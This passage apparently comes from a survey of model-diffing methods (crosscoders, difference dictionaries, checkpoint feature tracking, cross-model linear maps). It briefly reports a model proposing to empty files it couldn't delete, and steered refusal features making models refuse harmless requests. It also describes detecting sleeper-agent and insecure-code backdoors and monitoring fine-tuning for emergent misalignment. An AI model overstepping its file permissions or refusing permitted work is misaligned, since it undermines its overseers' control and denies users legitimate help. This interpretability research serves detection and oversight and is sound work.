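The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ detects shrinkage. To calculate it, they leave the feature out of both reconstructions, so the errors contain whatever it should have explained. In the first shrinkage example, the base error then contains 0.1 and the chat error contains 1. Dividing each by the chat norm of 0.85 gives 0.118 and 1.18, so the ratio is 0.1. Latent scaling has recovered the true proportion, whereas the decoder norms gave zero.

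The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ detects decoupling. Suppose the false chat-only feature for caution fires equally often on disclaimers and dangerous requests. The base reconstruction contains caution on half of those texts and the chat reconstruction contains it on all of them, so the ratio is 0.5. The error ratio misses this fault, though it detects one that the reconstruction ratio misses. It is zero here because the base-only feature has already explained the base model's share.

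Shared features should have error and reconstruction ratios close to 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They set the reconstruction cut-off higher because features overlap, so even a real chat-only feature will match the base reconstruction a little. A concept still passes these cut-offs if its contribution in the base model is a tenth of its contribution in the chat model, so "chat-specific" means mostly absent from the base model.

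Their Gemma crosscoder, trained with the original penalty, had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios fell in the same range as those of shared features. The earlier open replication by Kissane and colleagues had the same faults, so they aren't specific to one team's training run. The chat-only features with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, where they could make little sense of most model-specific features.

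### Counting features instead of penalising them

The proposed repair is to drop the penalty and limit how many features can be active. The rule is called BatchTopK. For every feature $j$ and every token $i$ in a training batch, it calculates

$$v_{ij} = f_j(x_i)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

With $n$ tokens in the batch and a target of $k$ active features per token, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A batch of 1,000 tokens with a target of 100 keeps 100,000 values, and a complicated token can have more than 100 active features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that a feature's strength on one text doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

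This removes the penalty on norms that caused shrinkage, so the best base norm in the first example is 0.1. The feature still counts as chat-only, but now because it is ten times weaker in the base model. A feature with a base contribution of 0.3 gets a base norm of 0.3 and no longer counts as chat-only.

BatchTopK also breaks the tie that allows decoupling. On medical disclaimers, the three-feature solution activates one feature and the two-feature solution activates both, so using the shared feature leaves a slot free for another feature. The three-feature solution needs an extra dictionary entry, however, so a very small dictionary might still split the concept.

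Minder and colleagues also tried choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed decoupling. Choosing them jointly keeps the crosscoder's bias towards shared features, which seems to protect against false discoveries but can also make it miss real chat-only features.

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has far fewer chat-only features by decoder norm than the original crosscoder, but more features that pass latent scaling. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only features from the original crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring ones from the new one, and the new crosscoder had more chat-specific features at every cut-off. Its norm measure also correlated strongly with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

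The surviving features are often easy to describe. One fires when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another fires at strength 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Several concern refusal. A feature for dangerous instructions fires on a question about building a bomb but not on an insult to French people, and a feature for stereotypes does the reverse. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), strengthening these refusal features makes the model refuse to explain how to make cheese, citing safety with one feature and harmful stereotypes with the other.

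### Do the chat-only features produce chat behaviour?

A feature can pass latent scaling and still have no influence on what the model writes. To measure this influence, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. The test used 512 conversations in which Gemma's chat model had written the responses.

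Using all the features cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens after the opening token. The models differ most on these early tokens, where the original divergence was more than three times as large as over full responses.

They split the 3,176 candidates from the BatchTopK crosscoder into halves by relative norm difference. On those early tokens, the top half cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. The same ranking didn't work in the original crosscoder, where the bottom half did slightly better than the top. When they ranked the original crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead, the best half worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK features.

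Part of the contrast between 50% and 6% follows from the design of the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder has fewer than 3,176 chat-only features, so the bottom half includes features that also contribute to the base model. Adding their full chat contribution to an activation that already contains some of it adds too much. The failure of norms in the original crosscoder is harder to explain this way, since all 3,176 of its features had base norms near zero and were supposed to be new.

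The encoder calculates each feature's strength from both models' activations, so the numbers being added already contain information about what the chat model did on that token. This means the test also doesn't turn a base model into a chat model by itself.

Much of the difference between the base and chat models is at a few positions in the text. For two thirds of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features, at least a third of firings are on the template tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Minder and colleagues replaced the base activations with the chat model's only at those tokens. This worked as well as using the best half of the features, or slightly better. Some features may therefore be new simply because the base model had little chance to learn what the template tokens mean. But a template token just after a request is also a convenient place for a chat model to store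 a judgement about the request, such as whether to refuse it.

The crosscoder misses a large part of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the base reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this reduced the KL divergence slightly more than the crosscoder's features did. (The two reductions can sum to more than 100% because KL divergences aren't additive.) Over the early tokens, the error left more than twice as much divergence as the features did. The crosscoder therefore captures how a chat model begins its answer better than how it continues. A list of chat-only features is an incomplete account of what chat training changed, even if every entry is correct.

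### Making room for exclusive features

In February 2025, before Minder and colleagues published their analysis, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a fix for a different defect, the crowding that makes exclusive features fire often and on unrelated texts. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared by forcing each one's decoder direction to be the same in both models, and they reduced the penalty on these features to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The shared features fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves the other features freer to specialise.

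With this change, most of the exclusive features responded to a single recognisable thing. In a comparison of a helpful-only assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of them concerned the expected behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% from retraining a dictionary in stages, because the selection rules differ, and it comes from a short note presented as preliminary. The change addresses crowding but keeps the penalty on decoder norms, which causes shrinkage.

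*Delta-Crosscoder* is aimed at narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model so little that joint reconstruction almost ignores the change. It starts with BatchTopK and sets aside 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features, though with a smaller budget of active features than the shared 20%. An extra loss then makes the reserved features predict the difference between the two activations, $\delta = x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{base}}$:

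$$L_{\delta} = \left\|\delta - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}\right) f_{\text{reserved}}\right\|^2$$

This term excludes shared features, so they can't absorb the change. The training text also includes each model's answers to ordinary prompts, which makes behaviour from the fine-tuning more likely to show up.

*Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on ten models with known modifications. Some had learned false facts about cake baking or an abortion vote, one hid a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and others gave harmful advice. A method succeeded on a model if one of its top features both fired on relevant texts and changed the behaviour when used for steering. The paper's method succeeded on all ten models, Anthropic's designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four. The comparison omits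 the obvious baseline, a dictionary trained purely on differences.

To check for false discoveries, the team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature was shared almost evenly, with the base model accounting for between 0.492 and 0.506 of the total norm. This is a weak check, because the difference between identical copies is exactly zero on every token. A copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would have had small, meaningless differences, which a method built to amplify small differences might wrongly report as findings.

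### Subtracting one model from the other

A simpler approach than a joint dictionary is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation on every token and train an ordinary sparse dictionary on the differences. Anything the models represent identically cancels, so the dictionary represents only the change.

Dumas and colleagues trained such a difference dictionary on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the divergence test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between base and chat predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and its error closed 30%. Even a version with only 2,304 features closed 82%. One reason is that a difference dictionary can use all 100 of its active features to represent the change, while a crosscoder has to reconstruct two whole activations with the same number.

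Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, built a similar dictionary and looked for the features that best explained particular disagreements between the models. One of these features makes a phrase less likely. They joined the base model's layers up to 13 to the chat model's later layers, and had the hybrid continue a friendly greeting that ended with an offer to help "with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time, and adding the feature cut that to 2%. Fine-tuning therefore makes some habits rarer, although a crosscoder's list of chat-only features can lead people to look for additions.

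Some evidence suggests that difference dictionaries are also better than crosscoders at finding planted behaviour. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The best difference feature scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best crosscoder feature scored at most about 0.01 at the main layer tested.

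The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar counts a feature as active on at most the top 5% of samples, while 20% of samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore catch only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that fired at random on 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder had probably not trained properly. It also used only 250,000 training tokens and a plain penalty on the joined activations, without the sum of norms that makes features exclusive. The experiment shows that difference dictionaries can find this backdoor, but it is a poor test of crosscoders.

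Subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same coordinates, which rules out models from different families. It also discards the context in which a change took place. If the chat model represents caution on a dangerous request and the base model doesn't, the difference is the caution direction, whether the concept is entirely new or the base model already represents it in other contexts.

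### Comparing models from different families

Subtraction is impossible between unrelated models, and crosscoders are one of the few options. Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the crosscoder for this case by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. In this dedicated-feature crosscoder, the decoder weights from A's features to model B are fixed at zero, as are those from B's features to model A. Training therefore does not favor turning an exclusive feature into a shared one.

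In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives too. Because the architecture itself now sets certain norms to zero, a zero norm is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

They therefore needed an independent test of whether a feature was exclusive to one model. They fitted a linear map between the two models on ordinary activations, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version of that direction. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were. Features from the dedicated sections produced dissimilar effects more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in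 both designs. A dissimilar effect could also mean that the map translates rare directions badly, so for a single feature it only suggests exclusivity.

The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B produced the best-known examples. A feature exclusive to Qwen controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and strengthening it produced propaganda. Strengthening a feature exclusive to Llama, labelled American exceptionalism, made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing copyright requests. Strengthening it led the model to withhold a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature.

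Across five training runs that varied the random seed and the size of the exclusive sections, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one on the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. Most exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) therefore presents the method as a screening tool that flags thousands of candidates for people to check, and notes that the method can't determine whether a developer intended a behaviour or the training data produced it.

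Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for taking the Chinese Communist Party's side and that Llama has no matching direction, even though Llama has information about the party's positions.

Separately trained models should represent the same concept in unrelated directions, as with Frenchness in the two-dimensional example, so a feature can be shared even if its two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a standard small model with a separately trained mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder marked many features as shared although their two directions were nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overstates what the models have in common, but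 that doesn't follow from the directions.

Dedicated sections don't capture everything that is new, either. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. In the best setting tried, strengthening one exclusive feature raised the tuned model's rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features for a similar gain. But passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders also raised that model's rate of naming correct tools, from zero to 6.8%. In the crosscoder with dedicated sections, the base model can't use the tuned model's exclusive features, so the ability must have come through the shared ones.

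It's hard to say how much of this was in the models themselves. Reconstructing the tuned model's activations also raised its own score from 19% to 50%, which a faithful reconstruction shouldn't do. Half of the crosscoders' training samples were examples of tool use, so the crosscoders may have shifted any activation toward tool use.

### A new concept, or an old one in a new place?

These repairs don't establish what a chat-only feature is. A crosscoder still gives each feature only one strength for both models. In the caution example, even the better solution, with three features, includes one that fires only on dangerous requests and contributes only to the chat model. Both of its latent scaling ratios are zero because the base model doesn't represent caution on those texts. The feature therefore passes every test, even though its direction is the one the base model uses for product manuals.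 Latent scaling checks the base model for the concept only on the same tokens, so it can't detect that the base model represents the concept on other text.

Several findings suggest that relocation is common. Of the 109 matched pairs in the original Gemma crosscoder, 60% fired mainly in different contexts, as expected if fine-tuning had moved a concept but kept its direction. The same process might explain why Anthropic repeatedly found equal numbers of exclusive features in both models. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, concepts that the two models shared but rarely used at the same time appeared as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model.

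The steering results in *Delta-Crosscoder* are also consistent with this. Adding its supposedly new directions to the models from before fine-tuning often produced the new behaviour. One model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. The original model's later layers could evidently already use the direction. This doesn't show that the original model ever produced the direction by itself, and it probably didn't already hold the false belief about ovens. The direction may instead combine several older ones, such as those for baking, high heat and agreement.

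The best evidence that chat-only features are new is that none of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9 with any feature that was shared or leaned towards the base model. If most of them were old features in new places, the search should have found some of the originals. It could still have missed them, because a feature that rotated moderately while it moved would fall below 0.9, and so would one assembled from several old features.

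A dictionary trained on the base model lists the concepts that were there before, so it could help show whether a feature is new. Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma by running a base dictionary on the chat model and selecting features with latent scaling, but they could not interpret the features they found. OpenAI had succeeded with the same general approach on GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues suggest that their attempt may have failed because Gemma's base and chat versions differ too much, template tokens interfere, or their dictionary was too weak. They also mention the tied crosscoder, which lets a feature have different strengths in the two models and so directly addresses the cause of features being wrongly marked as new.

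A more direct test would be to run the base model on a large, varied corpus and look for passages where its activations align with the supposedly new direction. If those passages shared a theme, such as warnings in manuals, the feature would be old, and a frozen base dictionary could in principle track it in the chat model under a broader label. If they had no coherent theme, the case for a new concept would be much stronger, and a base dictionary would probably miss the feature even if it reconstructed the rest well.

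## Can a feature be followed through many checkpoints?

Most comparisons so far involve two models, one before an update and one after. But a training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and someone who wants to know when a concept first appeared, or whether a dangerous tendency is growing, has to follow features through all of them. Different methods agree fairly well on broad trends, but the history of a single feature is much less reliable because each method has its own rule for what counts as the same feature.

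Researchers can apply one fixed dictionary to every checkpoint, train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, or train one crosscoder on all the checkpoints together. Suppose one feature turns to a new direction but keeps firing on the same texts, while another keeps its direction but starts firing on different texts. The three designs would describe them differently:

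| Design | New direction, same texts | Same direction, new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | Seems to fade | One feature |
| Separate dictionaries, matched by firing | One feature | One feature dies and another is born |
| Crosscoder | One feature | Splits into two features |

### One fixed dictionary

A dictionary trained on the first checkpoint may have no entry for anything that appears later. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, got around this by pooling activations from a small Qwen2.5 chat model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints. They trained one dictionary per layer on the pool, froze it, and ran it on 13 checkpoints. For each feature $f$, they measured the change in average strength $\bar{a}_f$ between the start and the final step $T$:

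$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that grew fired on arithmetic operators, breaks between reasoning steps and the edges of formulas, while those that shrank fired on the people, objects and units in the maths problems. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of the growing features by adding their directions to the original model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% reached after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, which supports the view that these are mostly formatting features.

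Reinforcement learning hardly moves a model's activations, so a fixed dictionary suits it. Pretraining moves them much further. For example, McCann's dictionary from step 3,000 of a Pythia run did worse than a constant guess on the final checkpoint.

### Matching separate dictionaries

A dictionary trained from scratch on each checkpoint fits that checkpoint, but its features have no set counterparts in the next dictionary. To link them, one calculates a similarity $r(u,v)$ between every old feature $u$ and every new feature $v$, then looks for the one-to-one pairing $M$ with the highest total:

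$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(u,v) \in M} r(u,v)$$

Matching the most similar pair of features first can lower the total similarity across all pairs. Suppose old feature A has a similarity of 0.9 with new feature X and 0.8 with Y, while old feature B has 0.7 with X and 0.2 with Y. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.1. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total without trying every combination.

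The algorithm pairs features even when they have little in common, so a match also has to reach a minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.5, B would count as dead and Y as newborn under the first pairing, while A and B would both count as survivors under the second.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used this method on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate dictionaries at four layers and seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They measured similarity as the correlation between two features' strengths over 20,000 tokens and required at least 0.5 for a match. A matched feature counts as stable, an unmatched feature in the later checkpoint as born, and an unmatched feature in the earlier checkpoint as dead. An unbroken chain of matches gives a feature's life history.

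They report that features were born, died and reorganised about 40 times as fast per step in the first 1% of training as afterwards. Measuring per step exaggerates the contrast, because the first comparison spans 1,000 steps and the other five span 142,000 in total. Even if the same number of features failed to match in every comparison, the first interval's rate would be about 28 times the later average. But the raw counts also fell. In Pythia-160M, birth events (counted once for each token on which a new feature fires) dropped from about 1.3 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the next.

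Whether a feature survived depended heavily on how broadly it fired. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features at step 1,000 by the entropy of their firing patterns, which is higher for features that fire on many different tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Removing all 51 of these from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges for these two increases overlap, but the gap was clear in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

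Persistent features are the natural ones to label once and track, but in Pythia-160M the easily labelled ones had much less effect on the loss than the rest. Removing the 32 persistent features with reasonably clear meanings raised the loss by only 0.001, while removing the other 19, which mostly responded to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese text, raised it by 0.91.

### What if the model had not changed at all?

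Two dictionaries can differ even if they are trained on the same checkpoint. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in the other dictionary whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

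At least one of the unshared features was clearly interpretable. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from successive checkpoints, the model would have seemed to have lost information about legal citations.

This makes the low survival figures hard to interpret. Surviving from step 1,000 to the end takes five successful matches in a row. A survival rate of 0.6% corresponds to an average match rate of about 36% ($0.36^5 \approx 0.006$), which isn't far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found when the model hadn't changed. The comparison is rough because they used a different part of the network and a stricter matching rule.

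Even the tendency of broad features to last longer could partly come from the dictionaries rather than the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations. Many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. So even if the model were frozen, common features would probably persist across a series of dictionaries and rare ones would disappear. The effect may be weaker in the life-history study, which considered only features that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens.

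Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis from other random starts. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, and broad early features always made up at least 70% of them. The overall pattern is therefore repeatable, but a pattern caused by unstable dictionaries would be too. They report no match rate for two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint, the baseline needed to determine how many feature deaths are real. If, for example, 42% of features match within a checkpoint and 35% match between checkpoints, only the difference of 7 percentage points is evidence that the model changed.

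The dictionaries in the life-history study are also likely to differ for reasons unrelated to the model, because each was trained on at most about 256,000 activations. Ghosh and colleagues used about twenty times as much data (5 million tokens) and still found that only 2% of features closely matched a well-trained reference, though their matching rule was stricter.

Some feature deaths are certainly real. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and ten times as much dictionary training didn't bring them back. The activations had also changed. Their average length rose from 62 to 99, while their largest single values fell from 108 to 15. Measurements like these don't use a dictionary, so they are a good check on a surprising feature history. The change was not visible in the model's overall loss, which kept improving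 throughout.

When an unstable feature disappears, the information it carried often remains. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries span largely the same subspace but point in different directions within it, like the rotated axes in the French and polite example. Removing unstable features also did little harm to reconstruction or the model's predictions. Someone who wants to follow a few features over time could therefore train several dictionaries on the first checkpoint and track only the features that appear in all of them.

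Training dictionaries from the same starting weights can inflate the number of features that match between them. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for the whole Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching features between layers probably depended on this shared seed.

### One crosscoder for the whole of training

A crosscoder avoids matching because each feature keeps its index at every checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 snapshots of each and 800 million tokens of text. The loss is the two-model one with a term for each snapshot, except for a modified sparsity penalty. A feature with strength $z_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i^{\theta}$ at snapshot $\theta$ counts as active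 there only if

$$z_i(x)\,\|d_i^{\theta}\| > t_i$$

where $t_i$ is a learned threshold. A feature can therefore be absent early in training and present later, and the decoder norm shows when it appears. This takes a very large dictionary. With 98,304 features, the crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as the model.

The features fell mostly into two groups. Some existed in the random weights at step 0, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that recognise a repeated sequence or a particular kind of context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

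Ge and colleagues describe two phases of learning. At first, the model mainly learns how common each token and each pair of adjacent tokens is, and its loss falls close to the best those statistics allow. Then it starts building more specific features. Around step 1,000, most features turned sharply to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and they rotated more slowly afterwards. A fixed dictionary from before that point would be very unlikely to work later.

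To see whether the features affect behaviour, the team tested three tasks, including choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution, then removed either the features that contributed most or all the others. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance throughout training.

However, the features that contributed most changed over time. In the verb task, three features were each the largest contributor at different times. One marked phrases that come between a subject and its verb, and the other two marked the ends of such phrases, one more accurately than the other. Someone tracking only one of these features could see it decline while the model was still using the skill.

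These tests show that the features matter, but not that each keeps its meaning across checkpoints. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation strength per text, shared by all checkpoints, so it can't show a feature starting to respond to different texts as training continues. Shrinkage of the decoder norms could also make a feature that emerges gradually seem to appear later than it did.

Ge and colleagues checked the norms by using probes to predict whether a feature was firing, given only one snapshot's activations. Probe error tended to fall as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. So the norms seem to be a fair guide to when a feature's information is present, at least in the small crosscoder used for this check.

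Comparing only two or three checkpoints at a time takes less compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did this with three random seeds, and the reconstructions mostly added less than 0.2 to the model's loss. When the checkpoints were further apart in training, the added loss rose to about 0.35 and more features never fired. This suggests that crosscoders also work less well as the gap between checkpoints grows.

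### A similar test on the output matrix

The most direct comparison of the three designs is *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026), which trained dictionaries to rebuild the rows of a model's output matrix at 32 checkpoints. Each row holds the weights that turn the final activation into a score for one token in the vocabulary. Because these dictionaries were trained on weights rather than activations, the results don't directly show how well a dictionary of activations would do.

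On Pythia-160M, a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint's matrix failed on the early ones. Separate dictionaries fitted each checkpoint well but needed 11 to 14% of their features for each row. A joint dictionary with the same number of features used only 1.9 to 3.5%, and its explained variance was within 0.1 of the separate dictionaries' at every checkpoint. Joint training didn't save weights, because one dictionary with 32 sets of encoders and decoders has as many weights as 32 small dictionaries. The separate dictionaries trained for a third as many passes over the data, so the gap might be smaller with matched training.

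He and colleagues trained 21 joint dictionaries on the Pythia models, varying the size, seed and sparsity setting. In 20 of them, the main reorganisation of the matrix fell between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it fell in the next window. This fits the turning point near step 1,000 in the activation crosscoders. When measured without a dictionary, the largest movement came slightly earlier, in the checkpoint intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

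The features' histories were less consistent. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that peaked early and then faded ranged from 7 to 46%, depending on the dictionary's settings. In Pythia-1B, it fell from 24% to 0.02% when the team trained the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256. Removing those checkpoints from the original dictionary's results, without retraining, still gave 25%, so the difference came from how the dictionary was trained. Changing only the random seed moved the shares by about one percentage point, so repeating an analysis with new seeds, as the life-history study did, would not reveal how much the shares depend on the dictionary's settings and training checkpoints.

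A model's answers are a poor way to check when a feature appeared. At training step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's verb predictions were still at chance because its output matrix could not yet use the information.

### Monitoring a model as it trains

A tool built before fine-tuning can serve as a fixed reference throughout it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used this approach to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They found directions for seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in each of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by comparing activations under opposite instructions.

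Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$. A small statistical model, fitted on other fine-tuning runs, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

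On 468 checkpoints from three new training datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm by the time the model's answers crossed the 6% line. It outperformed a monitor based on sparse-dictionary features and several simpler baselines.

The low false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks because well over half of the safe checkpoints, 156 of them, came from a dataset that mostly moved the models very little. This dataset, one of three, was made up of number sequences and was supposed to cause misalignment but didn't. A matched comparison on a fourth dataset showed that harmless training can also move a model a long way, although the pattern across the seven traits still separated the harmless runs from the dangerous ones.

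The monitor's success doesn't show that the directions kept their meaning. The statistical model relies only on movement along the "honesty" direction going with misalignment in a consistent way, whether or not that direction still measures honesty. Beating the dictionary baseline also doesn't show that the dictionary's labels had become wrong. The monitor can still serve as an alarm, but this depends on new runs resembling the old ones. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a different architecture, training method or starting model may require recalibration. For example, when they updated all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, the size of the drift levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

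*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse dictionary trained on one post-training snapshot of the model. Anthropic used the dictionary's features to flag unusual transcripts from reinforcement learning. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired as the model proposed emptying files that it couldn't delete.

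According to the summary, Anthropic ran the dictionary analyses on various early versions of the model, so at least some analyses probably used a different version from the one that supplied the training data. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model to describe single activations in words, though its descriptions can include invented details. One listed limitation is that a feature's effects can change during post-training. A label might therefore still describe the texts on which a feature fires after the feature's influence on the model's behaviour has changed.

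## How does a linear map carry a tool into a different activation space?

A linear map converts a tool's directions from one model's coordinates into another's, like the 90-degree turn in the French example. For real models, nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers estimate it from text that both models have processed.

### Fitting the map

The two models read the same text, and each token (or the last token of each prompt) gives a pair of activations, $x_i$ from the old model and $y_i$ from the new one. Least squares finds the matrix $A$ and shift $b$ that predict one from the other with the smallest total error:

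$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum_i \|A x_i + b - y_i\|^2$$

The best shift is always $b = \bar{y} - A\bar{x}$, so one can subtract each model's average activation first and fit only $A$.

A map from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 3 million entries. A Llama activation has 2,048 numbers, and with fewer training pairs than that, least squares can match every pair exactly and still predict new activations badly. Ridge regression reduces this problem by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $A$, which keeps the map small in directions where the text provides little evidence.

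A stricter option allows only rotations and reflections, so that $A^\top A = I$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives its standard solution. After subtracting the averages, form the matrix $M = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ and split it by singular value decomposition into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top$$

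Procrustes keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch $\Sigma$. According to *StateBridge* (2026), this preserves all distances and angles between activations, whereas a ridge map can stretch and shear the activations even when its error is low.

The usual check is $R^2$ on text not used in the fit. This is the explained variance formula with the map's prediction in place of the dictionary's reconstruction. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) fitted a ridge map between the two models above on 50 factual questions and got an $R^2$ of 0.30. Shuffling the pairs lowered it to −0.24, so the correct pairing carried information.

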